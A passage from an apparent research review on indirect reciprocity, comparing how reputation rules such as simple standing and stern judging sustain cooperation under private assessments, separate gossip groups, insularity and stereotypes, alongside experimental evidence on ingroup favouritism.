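Only three of the 16 rules can resist all the others. One labels everybody bad, and it is always stable because its followers almost never help. Another, Shunning, is stable only when b/c falls in a narrow range. With an assessment error of 10 percent, that range is 5.96 to 6.43, and even there people help only about one time in nine.

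Simple standing is the only stable rule with a high level of cooperation. At the same error rate, it resists all 15 other rules if b/c is between 1.92 and 4.38. Below this range, image scorers invade, because they help slightly less often than the residents. Above it, mutants who call everybody good invade. The range widens as errors become rarer.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki checked both limits with simulations of 10,000 people, 3 percent of them mutants, and the results supported the calculation. They averaged 50 snapshots for most estimates but needed 3,000 for the upper limit at error rates below 10 percent, where residents and mutants earn almost the same. As in the 2012 simulations, nobody reproduced or changed strategy, so these runs test the payoffs but not how an invasion would unfold.

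Hilbe and colleagues reported in 2018 that simple standing fails to sustain cooperation under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the disagreement to the studies' different criteria. They asked whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents in a very large population, whereas Hilbe and colleagues simulated finite populations, where a mutant can also take over by luck, which matters a good deal when payoffs are this close.

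### Two kinds of unconditional cooperator

The mutant who calls everybody good sometimes mistakenly records someone as bad and refuses to help them, whereas Nakamura and Masuda's unconditional cooperator never refuses anyone.

The difference decides how large the benefit can be before residents lose. When errors are rare, a resident who follows simple standing refuses about 2μ of the people who ask, but only half of these refusals cost the resident a good name. The three types compare as follows:

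| Type | Chance of refusing | Chance of a refusal that others condemn | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 2μ | μ | (b − c)(1 − 2μ) |
| Calls everybody good | μ | μ | b(1 − 2μ) − c(1 − μ) |
| True unconditional cooperator | 0 | 0 | b(1 − μ) − c |

A mutant who calls everybody good loses as much reputation as a resident does but saves less by refusing to help. To first order in μ, the resident's payoff is therefore higher by μc, however large the benefit. Only terms of order μ² favor the mutant, so the mutant does better only if the benefit is very large.

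The resident earns μ(2c − b) more than a true unconditional cooperator. This difference is positive only when b/c is below 2, the limit that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derived in their study of the leading eight.

The next table shows how far apart the two mutants are. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report the first two limits for a 10 percent error rate, and the other figures follow from their equations.

| Assessment error | Image scorers invade below | Mutants who call everybody good invade above | True unconditional cooperators invade above |
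|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 | 4.38 | 2.18 |
| 5% | 1.38 | 6.4 | 2.04 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 26 | 2.00 |

For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 10 percent error rate, residents earn 1.63 and mutants who call everybody good earn 1.60. A true unconditional cooperator would earn 1.70 and invade.

So the range in the contest among 16 rules is wide only because a very simple mutant is left out. If both kinds of cooperator can appear, simple standing is stable only up to a b/c of about 2. With a 10 percent error rate, the stable range is narrow, from 1.92 to 2.18, but in the 2012 analysis no stable range remains.

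### Stern judging with private information

In all these studies, stern judging collapses. Uchida and Sasaki showed that it does so even without assessment errors. In their model, a fraction q of the population sees each act, and donors who mean to help fail with a small probability ε. If everyone sees every act and judges it correctly, a share 1/(1 + ε) of the population has a good reputation, which is 99 percent when ε is 0.01. If some people miss each act, the share falls to one half, even if those who see it always judge correctly.

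An act that some people miss starts a disagreement much as an error does. Suppose Ben means to repair Ana's roof but never turns up. People who notice record him as bad, while the others still have him down as good. From then on, the two sets of people reach opposite verdicts on anyone who deals with Ben. Uchida and Sasaki suggest that gaps in a shared record might do less damage, because people would still agree with each other.

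They calculated only the residents' average reputation and tested no mutants. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that half of a population of stern judges also thinks well of mutants who call everybody bad. Both therefore receive b/2 on average, but residents lose c/2 by helping, while the mutants help only rarely, when they record someone as good by mistake. These mutants therefore invade at any b/c and any error rate. Shunners also invade at any b/c.

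### Rules that also consider the donor's reputation

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extended their method to the six of the leading eight that consider the donor's previous reputation by adding a second number for each person, which records whether that person considers themselves good. They then tested all eight rules against true unconditional cooperators and defectors. In the main analysis, donors did the opposite of what they intended 3 percent of the time.

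The results depend mostly on how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient:

| Helping a bad recipient | Rules | Cooperation among residents | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good if the donor was good | Simple standing and three others | Nearly complete when assessment errors are rare | b/c between 1 and 2 when errors are rare |
| Bad if the donor was good, good if the donor was bad | Two rules | About 80% when assessment errors are rare | A wider range of b/c |
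| Bad in both cases | Stern judging and one other | At most half | Defectors always invade stern judging, and invade the other unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

The limits of 1 and 2 in the first row apply when donors never act against their intentions.

The two rules in the middle row are a compromise. Observers condemn a good donor who helps a bad recipient, so unconditional cooperators sometimes get a bad reputation, which makes it harder for them to invade. Condemning these donors also spreads disagreement, as it does under stern judging. However, a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping anybody. Observers approve of this help regardless of what they think of the recipient, which ends the disagreement about the donor.

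Fujimoto and Ohtsuki describe this as a trade-off between cooperation and resistance to unconditional cooperators. They did not test the eight rules against each other, so it is not known whether the two intermediate rules would resist mutants who judge differently.

### How many people see each act

In all three of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's studies, the whole population watches every act. They call this assumption highly idealized and leave partial observation to future work. The assumption matters a great deal for simple standing, because people who judge alone can agree about someone only if they have seen the same acts.

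If only one observer sees each act, two people base their opinions of a third on different acts, so those opinions agree no more often than by chance. The argument about averages then applies, and discriminators cannot earn more than both unconditional cooperators and defectors. This is consistent with the mixtures of discriminators and unconditional cooperators in the simulations by Okada and colleagues, where each player saw very few encounters.

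## How many separately judging groups can cooperation bear?

Stern judging sustains cooperation when everyone shares one record and fails when everyone judges alone, so it must stop working at some number of groups in between. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2023), in *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior*, studied this question with the model that produced the reputation figures given earlier. The results below come from the article's 2022 preprint. If the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up and people meet at random, then by their equations, stern judging can sustain cooperation with at most two groups.

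### Gossip groups and imitation

Kessinger and colleagues use the term "gossip groups" for groups whose members share one record, as in Nakamura and Masuda's model. In each round, everyone meets everyone else twice, once as donor and once as recipient, and each group judges a person by one randomly chosen act. In the main examples, each kind of error happens 2 percent of the time, with b = 2 and c = 1.

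*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, a later paper, compares this kind of record with fully public and fully private ones.

Nakamura and Masuda considered only rare mutants. Kessinger and colleagues let the shares of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors change from any starting mix. After each round, one person compares payoffs with another person picked at random and may copy that person's strategy. The chance of copying is

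1/(1 + e^(β(own payoff − other's payoff))),

where β is small, so a better payoff makes copying only slightly more likely. In a large population, a type's share then grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. People also copy members of other groups, so every group soon has the same mix of types, and a type's success depends on its payoff averaged over all groups.

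The model calculates how often two groups agree about a person by multiplying their average opinions of people of that type and group. This also assumes that the groups' opinions are independent within a type, which is a safer assumption when the groups judge different acts.

As before, θ = 1/[1 + (M − 1)ω], where ω is the outgroup interaction rate. People therefore meet at random when ω = 1 and never meet outsiders when ω = 0.

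### More groups, worse reputations

Kessinger and colleagues report that under stern judging, cooperation falls from 0.93 with one group to 0.71 with two. Solving their equations gives nearly the same figures, 0.94 and 0.70. The equations also give the following chances that one discriminator considers another good, if people meet at random:

| Number of groups | Stern judging | Shunning | Simple standing |
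|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 34% | 96% |
| 2 | 72% | 3.9% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 3.0% | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 2.5% | 89% |
| Infinitely many | 50% | 2.0% | 83% |
| Needed to keep out defectors | 67% | 4.0% | 67% |

Under stern judging, discriminators resist defectors when the population has two groups but not when it has three. People still think well of each other within their own group. But with three groups, two-thirds of encounters are with outsiders, who consider a discriminator good only about half the time.

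Shunning fails with two groups already, though only just. Suppose the hill record lists Ben as good and Carla helps him. The harbour observer almost certainly has a bad entry for Ben, because hardly anyone is good in another group's eyes, and therefore gives Carla a bad name for dealing with him. Her good deed earns her a good name only on the hill, where she will ask for help with probability θ. When errors are rare, helping therefore pays only if θb exceeds c, or

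b/c > 1/θ.

With random mixing, the limit is the number of groups, so two groups are the borderline case at b/c = 2, and errors of 2 percent are enough to let defectors invade. By then, discriminators in two groups help each other less than 4 percent of the time, so there is little cooperation for defectors to destroy.

Simple standing keeps defectors out however many groups there are. Even with infinitely many, discriminators consider each other good 83 percent of the time, well above the 67 percent they need. Unconditional cooperators are the greater threat. They already invade with three groups, where discriminators consider each other good less than the 92 percent of the time needed to keep them out, although the diagrams by Kessinger and colleagues show them invading for five or more.

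The earlier estimate, c/[b(1 − θ)], implies that discriminators make up about 63 percent of the resulting stable mixture with five groups, rare errors and b/c = 2. This is more than the half needed to keep out defectors at that ratio.

In this model, unconditional cooperators invade discriminators more easily when there are more groups. They invade when b/c is above 2.25 with two groups, 1.73 with three, and 1.49 with five. The corrected calculation for Nakamura and Masuda's model gave the opposite result, because all observers in their model watch the same act. In this model, the mill may have judged Carla by some act other than her refusal of Ben, so it may blame Emil for refusing her.

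### How many discriminators it takes

Even where discriminators are stable, they take over only from some starting mixes of the three types. Kessinger and colleagues plotted the direction of change for every mix. Under stern judging, the set of mixes that lead to an all-discriminator population, called its basin of attraction, shrinks as the number of groups grows.

The effect is easiest to see when the population contains only discriminators and defectors. With one group, discriminators take over if their initial share is above

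c/[b(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)],

where e is the chance that a donor who means to help fails. At b/c = 2 and with both errors at 2 percent, this is 53 percent, under stern judging and simple standing alike. With two groups, the equations give about 60 percent under simple standing and 82 percent under stern judging. With three groups under stern judging, no initial share is large enough.

With two groups, stern judging is therefore less robust than its stability against a rare mutant suggests. A few defectors cannot invade, but if a fifth of the population switched to defection at once, cooperation would be close to collapse.

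### The limit for other benefits

The following check on the number of groups is original to this report. It assumes very rare errors, donors who never fail to help, and random mixing. Setting θ = 1/M in Nakamura and Masuda's condition for stern judging gives

b/c > (M + 1)/2.

The same limit follows from average reputations. A discriminator is good in the home record and good half the time in each of the others, so its average reputation is (M + 1)/(2M). A defector is judged good whenever an observer considers the recipient bad, so its average is one minus the discriminator's, or (M − 1)/(2M). The difference is 1/M. Multiplied by b, this difference must exceed what a discriminator gives up on average by helping, c(M + 1)/(2M), so b/c must again exceed (M + 1)/2.

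Errors raise the limit somewhat. The last column comes from the equations of Kessinger and colleagues:

| Number of groups | Lowest b/c with very rare errors | Lowest b/c with both errors at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

When errors are very rare, stern judging can bear just under 2b/c − 1 groups. Three groups are therefore on the borderline at b/c = 2, and unsurprisingly fail when the error rate is 2 percent. The number of groups has no fixed maximum, but each additional group requires the benefit to rise by half the cost of helping.

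Groups of unequal size are less harmful than the same number of equal groups. With random mixing, θ is the chance that two people picked at random share a record, and the condition for stern judging can be written as

b/c > (1 + θ)/(2θ).

At b/c = 2, the chance that two random people share a record must exceed one-third. Two groups with 90 and 10 percent of the population meet this condition, since the chance is then 82 percent.

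Kessinger and colleagues also consider one large group alongside very many tiny ones, which amounts to a population where some people follow a public institution and the rest judge alone. If a fraction ν of the population follows the institution, two random people share a record with probability ν². At b/c = 2, the institution therefore needs to reach about 58 percent of the population. This assumes that people copy strategies from followers and non-followers alike. If non-followers copied only each other, they would have no reason to keep helping, since nobody would reliably reward them.

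Kessinger and colleagues suggest that the harm done by competing judgments may help explain why feudal and religious authorities gave way to centralized states, but they do not test this interpretation against historical data.

### What insularity does

People can compensate for a larger number of groups by dealing less with outsiders, which Kessinger and colleagues call insularity. An insular person meets fewer outsiders but treats them by the same rule as members of her own group.

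Nakamura and Masuda's condition shows how much insularity stern judging requires. For five groups and b/c = 2, it reduces to 5θ² > 1, so θ must be above about 0.45 and ω below about 0.31. The same calculation for other numbers of groups, again with very rare errors, gives:

| Number of groups | θ must be above | ω must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
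| 10 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Beyond about five groups, adding more hardly changes the share of encounters that must take place within groups, which approaches one-half, the value of c/b. But more groups mean more outsiders to meet, so people have to avoid each outsider more strictly. With fifty groups, a possible encounter with an outsider can take place at most about a fiftieth as often as one with an insider.

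Kessinger and colleagues likewise say that strong insularity can preserve cooperation under stern judging with as many as five groups. According to their equations, five groups require ω below about 0.26 when both error rates are 2 percent. At ω = 0.5, the value they use in their charts, cooperation under stern judging can survive with three groups instead of two.

They give two reasons why insularity helps. It raises discriminators' average reputation, because more encounters are between people who share a record, and it lowers the reputation that discriminators need to resist defectors. The first reason holds, but the formula in their supplement contradicts the second. For five groups under stern judging, with b/c = 2 and both errors at 2 percent, it gives:

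| ω | Discriminators in good standing | Needed to keep out defectors | Defectors in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 73.2% | 73.0% | 36% |

These averages weight each group's opinion by how often a person deals with that group. Discriminators need a better reputation as insularity rises, because defectors then mostly refuse to help their own neighbours. Observers in other groups think badly of many of those neighbours and so approve of the refusals. But discriminators' actual reputation rises faster and just overtakes the required level at ω = 0.25. Defectors' reputation falls, because their home group sees them refuse people it considers good and has more influence on whether they receive help.

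### Would people become more insular?

If insularity protects cooperation, it matters whether insularity would spread. Kessinger and colleagues tested this by adding a rare mutant to a population of discriminators. The mutant also discriminates but is less willing to interact with outsiders. In most of their analysis, the mutant and an outsider interact at a rate halfway between the mutant's ω and the residents' ω.

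If encounters inside and outside the group pay the same, the more insular mutant always earns more under stern judging, simple standing and shunning. Under image scoring, insularity makes no difference because insiders and outsiders have the same opinion of everyone. For stern judging with more than two groups and no failures to help, the mutant's advantage can be written as

(θ_m − θ_r)(b − c)(1/2 − μ),

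where θ_m and θ_r are the shares of the mutant's and the residents' encounters that take place within their own group. Insiders help each other with probability 1 − μ and outsiders with probability 1/2, so the mutant gains whenever she replaces an outsider with an insider.

Suppose there are five villages, people meet at random, and Carla alone prefers never to deal with other villages. Her encounters with outsiders then happen half as often as before, and the share of her encounters within the hill village rises from one-fifth to one-third. With b = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, she earns 0.66 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, compared with 0.60 for everyone else. Others would gain by copying her, and then a still more insular person could invade. In the end, nobody would deal with outsiders, and the five villages would be separate populations, each with its own public record.

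This result depends on how one counts payoffs. Kessinger and colleagues average them over the encounters that take place, so Carla loses nothing by having fewer. If total payoffs counted instead, she would be worse off, because discriminators also gain from encounters with outsiders, though less than from encounters with insiders. Kessinger and colleagues acknowledge that the same choice affects their finding that more insular populations have higher average payoffs. Insularity therefore spreads if people can replace missed encounters with others, or if they copy those who do best per encounter, but not if every missed encounter is a lost opportunity.

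Insularity also stops spreading if interactions with outsiders are valuable enough. Under stern judging with more than two groups, no failures to help and rare errors, residents resist more insular mutants if the net benefit b − c is more than about twice as large between groups as within them. The threshold is about two because outsiders help only half as often as group members. With two groups and occasional failures to help, the required ratio is between 2 and 2.4.

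Simple standing needs a much smaller premium, because outsiders already help each other nearly as often as insiders do, while shunning needs a larger one. In calculations for two groups, with b = 2 within groups and c = 1 everywhere, Kessinger and colleagues found that most populations moved to either random mixing or complete isolation. But under stern judging, b = 3 between groups led to intermediate insularity, where people still dealt with outsiders but less often than with their own group.

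## What if outsiders are judged as a group or by another standard?

In Nakamura and Masuda's model, every village records a reputation for each outsider and judges all encounters by the same rule. But a real person from the hill who barely knows the harbour may think well or badly of harbour people in general, and may mind less when a neighbour lets down an outsider than when she lets down someone from the hill. Masuda included both possibilities in a separate model.

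### One reputation for a whole village

The population consists of infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. Members of a group know each other's personal reputations. Outsiders know only whether the group as a whole is good or bad, and this group reputation is the same for all of them. Social psychologists call the tendency to see members of other groups as alike "outgroup homogeneity".

If Emil refuses to help Ben, the harbour gets a bad name, which all of Emil's neighbours share. They lose it again when another harbour villager treats an outsider well. Meanwhile, Emil's neighbours judge him personally, and they may use a different rule to do so. The model has three rules in all:

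| The recipient is | The observer is | The verdict applies to |
|---|---|---|
| An insider | In the donor's group | The donor |
| An outsider | In the donor's group | The donor |
| An outsider | In another group | The donor's whole group |

Outside observers ignore encounters within a group because they don't know the recipient's personal reputation. Masuda also analysed a variant in which they do judge such encounters, and the results were roughly the same.

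Separate rules for the first two rows allow a double standard. The hill observer might condemn Carla for refusing a good neighbour but approve when she refuses someone from a village in good standing.

Each of the three rows can have any of 16 rules, which gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations. Donors can help everyone, nobody, only the good or only the bad, and they can treat insiders and outsiders differently, so they have 4 × 4 = 16 ways of behaving. Masuda tested each of these under every combination of rules, 65,536 cases in total, assuming that assessment errors are very rare.

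### Why only neighbours reward good conduct

The residents first had to beat each of the 15 other ways of behaving as a single mutant. Universal defection passes this test under every combination of rules. Masuda found another 588 stable cases in which people help each other at least some of the time, not counting duplicates that merely swap the words "good" and "bad". All 588 require

θb > c.

If Carla refuses someone she is supposed to help, she saves c but loses θb in help from her neighbours. Outsiders decide whether to help her based on the hill's reputation, which one person in a very large village barely affects.

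The condition is the same as b/c > 1/θ for stern judging with very many separate records, because in both models only Carla's neighbours can reward her. Outsiders have no entry for her in Masuda's model, and the entry they keep under stern judging is equally likely to be good or bad whatever she does.

Masuda points out that many models without groups have a similar condition, bq > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Here θ corresponds to q. If each person can keep track of only a fixed number of others, q falls as the population grows, and so does the reward for good conduct. Adding group reputations does not help, because they give an individual no reason to behave well.

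### Full cooperation or favouritism

A whole group may also start to behave differently, and unlike a single mutant it can change its group's reputation. Masuda tested groups that followed the residents' rules but behaved in a way that could spread from a single mutant when θb is less than c. Of the 588 cases, 440 survived, and in 270 of these insiders always help each other when errors are rare. The 270 cases fall into three types, shown here with payoffs for b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.6:

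| Outcome | Help to outsiders | Average payoff | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | b − c | 2.0 | 18 |
| Partial favouritism | 50% | (b − c)(1 + θ)/2 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Complete favouritism | 0% | (b − c)θ | 1.2 | 240 |

In all 270 cases, observers judge encounters between insiders by simple standing, stern judging or shunning. The differences come from how they judge encounters with outsiders.

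Full cooperation needs strict observers both at home and outside. Home observers must condemn Carla for refusing to help someone from a village in good standing, even though no neighbour suffers. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning all condemn such a refusal. Outside observers must use simple standing or stern judging, so that a village stays in good standing when its members refuse to help people from a village in bad standing.

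Partial favouritism arises when outside observers use image scoring or shunning instead. A village that refuses to help people from a bad village then becomes bad itself, and bad reputations spread until half the villages have one. Villagers still help anyone from a good village. The rates of help are the same as under stern judging with separate records and rare errors, but here everyone agrees which half of the villages are bad.

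Under complete favouritism, the home observer approves when Carla refuses to help outsiders, so nobody helps them. The large number of cases does not make this outcome more likely in practice, because many of the 240 cases differ only in how observers would judge help to outsiders, which nobody gives. Masuda's analysis also does not cover how any of these populations would arise.

A stricter test used groups that arrive from another stable population and bring their own rules. It left 140 cases: 8 with full cooperation, 4 with partial favouritism and 128 with complete favouritism. Close variants that earn the same payoff can still join even these.

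Full cooperation and favouritism are never both stable under the same combination of rules. As long as neighbours reward a good name, it is worth θb to Carla, however people treat outsiders. Whether she should help someone from a good village therefore depends only on how the hill observer would judge her. If she would keep her good name by helping and lose it by refusing, she gains θb − c by helping. If the observer would also approve of a refusal, she would lose c by helping and gain nothing. The same reasoning applies to people from bad villages, so each combination of rules has only one best way to treat outsiders.

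A lasting reduction in bias requires changing the observers' rules as well as persuading people to help deserving outsiders. Under rules that support complete favouritism, anyone who went back to refusing outsiders would save c and keep a good reputation. Masuda found that if observers use the same rule for all three kinds of judgment, only full cooperation survives, and only if that rule is simple standing or stern judging.

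Stern judging therefore causes no favouritism here, whereas with separate records it causes a great deal, even though nobody looks at group labels. The results differ because everyone in Masuda's model reads the same entry about a village, so donors and observers cannot disagree about it.

### When groups compete

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.2, θb = 0.6 is less than c, so a lone defector can invade even under full cooperation. If Emil stops helping, his neighbours refuse him, but outsiders still help him because the harbour has a good reputation. He earns (1 − θ)b = 2.4, while everyone else earns 2. Others at the harbour gain by copying him until the harbour loses its good reputation. Once everyone there defects, they all earn nothing.

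Emil does better than his neighbours, but a village of defectors does worse than other villages. Masuda argues that competition between groups could therefore protect cooperation. If successful groups replace unsuccessful ones much faster than new mutants appear, a group that defectors have taken over will probably disappear before defection arises elsewhere. Cooperation then needs only b > c instead of θb > c. In 3 of the 270 cases, all with partial favouritism, θ must also be above 0.41 or 0.5. Complete favouritism benefits from group competition in the same way as full cooperation. Masuda did not simulate this process.

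### Stereotypes that cover insiders too

In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu and colleagues let people stereotype their own group as well. An observer forms a stereotype of a group by judging one randomly chosen member and applying that judgment to every member. A discriminator uses the stereotype with probability p and otherwise looks up the recipient's personal reputation. Looking it up may slightly reduce the discriminator's payoff. The main examples have two equal groups, random mixing and stern judging.

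If the population contains only discriminators, stereotypes can increase cooperation. They are less accurate than personal reputations, but when more people share them, donors and observers disagree less. Cooperation is highest when everyone uses only stereotypes or only personal reputations, whichever people share more widely. If both are private, the choice makes no difference.

Defectors change the picture. A donor who relies on a stereotype takes no account of what the recipient has done, so a good personal name is worth at most (1 − p)b. Discriminators cannot survive if this is less than c, which means that p must be below

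1 − c/b.

This is Masuda's condition again, with 1 − p replacing θ as the chance that a donor considers the recipient's own conduct. For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on p is two-thirds. Kawakatsu and colleagues calculated outcomes for these payoffs with a 2 percent error rate and public information. Discriminators were stable at p = 0 but not at 0.67 or 1, where the only stable outcome was universal defection. Results were similar when each group kept its own records.

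Stereotyping can also spread before it does this damage. When looking up personal reputations lowers payoffs enough, discriminators who always stereotype get higher payoffs than those who never do, and so replace them. Defectors, who could not have invaded the original population, then invade the stereotypers, which is why Kawakatsu and colleagues compare stereotyping to a Trojan horse.

Making personal reputations easier to look up may not immediately reverse the shift to stereotypes. In one example, people who started out relying on stereotypes still did so about 85 percent of the time when a lookup reduced their payoff by 0.35, and stopped completely only when the reduction was smaller.

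In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different kind of stereotype. Their population has a public record and no groups. Residents look up each recipient, but a mutant sometimes uses the residents' overall reputation instead. If 95 percent of residents are good, the mutant then treats any recipient as good with probability 0.95.

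They searched for stable combinations of a reputation rule and a way of behaving, including rules that consider the donor's own reputation. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and both kinds of error at 2 percent, they found 25 stable combinations with some cooperation when mutants never stereotyped and 60 when they always did. Eight of the new combinations cooperate about as much as the leading eight and use the same reputation rules, differing only in what a bad donor does when meeting a bad recipient.

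The newly stable combinations could already resist unconditional defectors, who never consult reputations, and were unstable only because other cooperative strategies could invade. In this model only mutants stereotype, so they sometimes help or refuse the wrong people, while residents make no such mistakes. More combinations are therefore stable because the mutants compete less well. This does not show that a population of stereotypers, the case Kawakatsu and colleagues studied, would resist invasion.

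### Do people use a double standard?

Experiments with people can test these models' assumptions about donors and observers. The experiments described here don't test evolutionary stability, because strategies in them don't spread according to their payoffs.

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people pay more attention to a recipient's reputation when judging insiders. They preregistered the hypothesis, recruited 604 participants in Japan, and divided them into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant read 16 scenarios in which a donor either kept money or gave it to a recipient, who received three times the amount. The donor and the recipient could each belong to either group. The recipient had given money in either all or none of the last five rounds. Participants rated the donor's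 reputation from 0 to 100.

When the donor had helped, the recipient's reputation mattered more if both people were insiders than if both were outsiders. The difference in ratings between helping a good recipient and helping a bad one was 6.0 points larger for insiders (95 percent credible interval 3.3 to 8.8). When the donor had refused, group membership made no clear difference (−1.0 points, interval −3.8 to 1.7).

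Stern judging condemns help to a bad recipient, while simple standing approves of it. Participants were slightly closer to stern judging when they assessed insiders, though they still generally rated such help as good. This result gives some support to Masuda's use of separate rules, but a single rule for everyone, as in Nakamura and Masuda's model, approximates these ratings reasonably well.

Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient as bad, but those who refused a bad recipient only as neutral. Neither simple standing nor stern judging describes this pattern well. If "neutral" meant that half of the refusals to bad recipients earned a good reputation, a donor would lose b/2 on average per such refusal in a single group where helping is always good. Unconditional cooperators would then do better than discriminators whenever b/c is above 2.

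Tateishi and Imada departed from their preregistered analysis by using Bayesian estimates and a simpler comparison of conditions. They also asked participants whether they would give money to each donor. In these answers, the recipient's reputation mattered no more for insiders than for outsiders. Participants were also more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to donors who had refused a bad one, although they rated the reputation of those who had refused a good recipient lower. Tateishi and Imada suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who gave every time, but they have no clear explanation. The result is hard to reconcile with all these models, which assume that donors prefer to help people with better reputations.

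Earlier experiments have given conflicting results on whether people consider the recipient's reputation. According to Tateishi and Imada, Milinski and colleagues found that seeing that someone had refused a defector did not lead players to treat that person any better. If people judge only the act, they are using image scoring, under which discriminators are never stable.

Stronger evidence of a double standard comes from an experiment on punishment in Papua New Guinea by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), which Masuda discusses. Third parties could pay to punish an unfair donor. They punished more when the donor came from their own group, and more still when the recipient did too. This fits a population whose observers are strict about conduct between insiders and lenient about conduct toward outsiders, which complete favouritism requires in Masuda's model. But the experiment's main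 finding was that people punished more on behalf of victims from their own group. Masuda's model cannot reproduce this, because with infinitely many groups an outside observer almost never belongs to the recipient's group.

### Does reputation matter across group lines?

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews research dominated by two explanations of ingroup favouritism. According to social identity theory, people favour their group because it is part of how they see themselves. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues instead proposed bounded generalized reciprocity, the theory that people treat their group as a system of indirect reciprocity. In this theory, people help insiders because they expect help from other insiders and want to keep a good reputation among them.

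Imagawa and colleagues (2026) tested the part about expectations with 287 participants in Japan. Two players each chose between a safe option that always paid 100 yen and a cooperative option that paid 200 yen if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The percentages who cooperated, and who expected their partner to, were:

| Partner | Cooperated | Expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
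| Person of unknown group | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

Participants who expected more from insiders than from outsiders were also more likely to favour insiders. This supports the idea that a group label alone changes what people expect of others. Nakamura and Masuda's donors don't take such expectations into account. But participants stated their expectations after choosing, so they may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Yamagishi's theory also predicts that people treat outsiders and strangers alike, but participants cooperated less with outsiders than with strangers. Imagawa and colleagues say this difference could be due to chance.

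The part of the theory about reputation has fared worse. Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, ran five online studies in which participants divided or invested 100 lottery tickets. In the first two studies, future partners either would or would not see the participant's choice. In the other three, the current partner either could or could not gossip to a future partner. The average number of tickets given was:

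| Study | Participants | Reputation at stake | Reputation not at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 619 | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 607 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 613 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 360 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 615 | 45.4 | 40.7 |

The first four studies used artificial groups, and the fifth used Republicans and Democrats just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In all five, people gave more when their reputation was at stake, and the size of this effect did not depend significantly on whether insiders or outsiders were involved. In the fifth study, people gave more to members of their own party, but they gave more to members of both parties when their reputation was at stake.

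These results favour Nakamura and Masuda's assumption that outsiders keep track of individuals. If outsiders considered only a person's group, as in Masuda's model, a good personal reputation would not help anyone dealing with them. But Romano and colleagues told participants that they would meet more people and whether those people would know what they had done, while Yamagishi's theory concerns what people assume when they aren't told. Someone who deals mostly with neighbours might usually care little about outsiders' opinions but still respond when an outsider's opinion clearly matters.

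Gossip may cross group lines. According to Tateishi and Imada, *Group-bounded indirect reciprocity and intergroup gossip*, by Imada, Mifune and Zibell, found that people expect gossip from both insiders and outsiders about how they treat insiders. This supports Nakamura and Masuda's assumption that outside observers judge encounters within a group, an assumption that Masuda's main model leaves out.

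## What happens when strategies and rules are left to evolve?

The invasion tests check whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents of a very large population. In a group of fifty people, a mutant who earns no more than anyone else can still take over by luck. New types also keep appearing, so a harmless one may spread first and make it easier for a harmful one to follow. The outcome depends on whom people copy, and people may change how they judge others as well as how they act. Simulations that include these effects show that a rule can win the competition between groups and still leave its followers vulnerable to defectors.

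### Thousands of strategies in groups of fifty

In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) let 2,080 strategies compete. Each strategy combines a reputation rule with a way of behaving, and both may depend on the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. Everyone in a group of 50 watches every act and keeps a private record.

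Mutations are so rare that each mutant strategy either takes over the group or disappears before the next one arises. To find a mutant's chance of taking over, Murase and Hilbe simulated every possible split of the 50 people between each pair of strategies. This took about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer. A mutant that earns the same as the residents takes over one time in 50.

In a single group, cooperation rarely evolved. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had shown that simple standing is stable in a large population with private records, but its followers can't spread when they are rare among defectors. Under simple standing, a defector with a bad reputation regains a good one by refusing to help another defector with a bad reputation. In a population of defectors, an observer who follows this rule therefore considers half of the others good and helps that half.

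The most successful strategy, L1, is one of the leading eight and avoids this mistake. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a donor in good standing refuses a recipient in bad standing. A bad defector who refuses another bad defector therefore stays bad. With a 1 percent error rate, an observer who follows L1 considers only about 9 percent of a large population of defectors good.

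L1 can therefore replace defectors, but in a single group it doesn't last. Unconditional cooperators earn almost the same as L1's followers, so they eventually take over by chance, and defectors then easily replace them. Average cooperation stayed below 20 percent, and it was close to zero when Murase and Hilbe allowed only strategies that ignore the donor's own reputation, such as simple standing and stern judging.

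Testing each strategy against only unconditional cooperators and defectors would have been misleading. L2, a stricter relative of L1, does well in such a test because its observers judge good donors to be bad if they help bad recipients. But when all the strategies compete, simple standing, which could never have established itself among defectors, can do so by invading L2.

### How groups change the outcome

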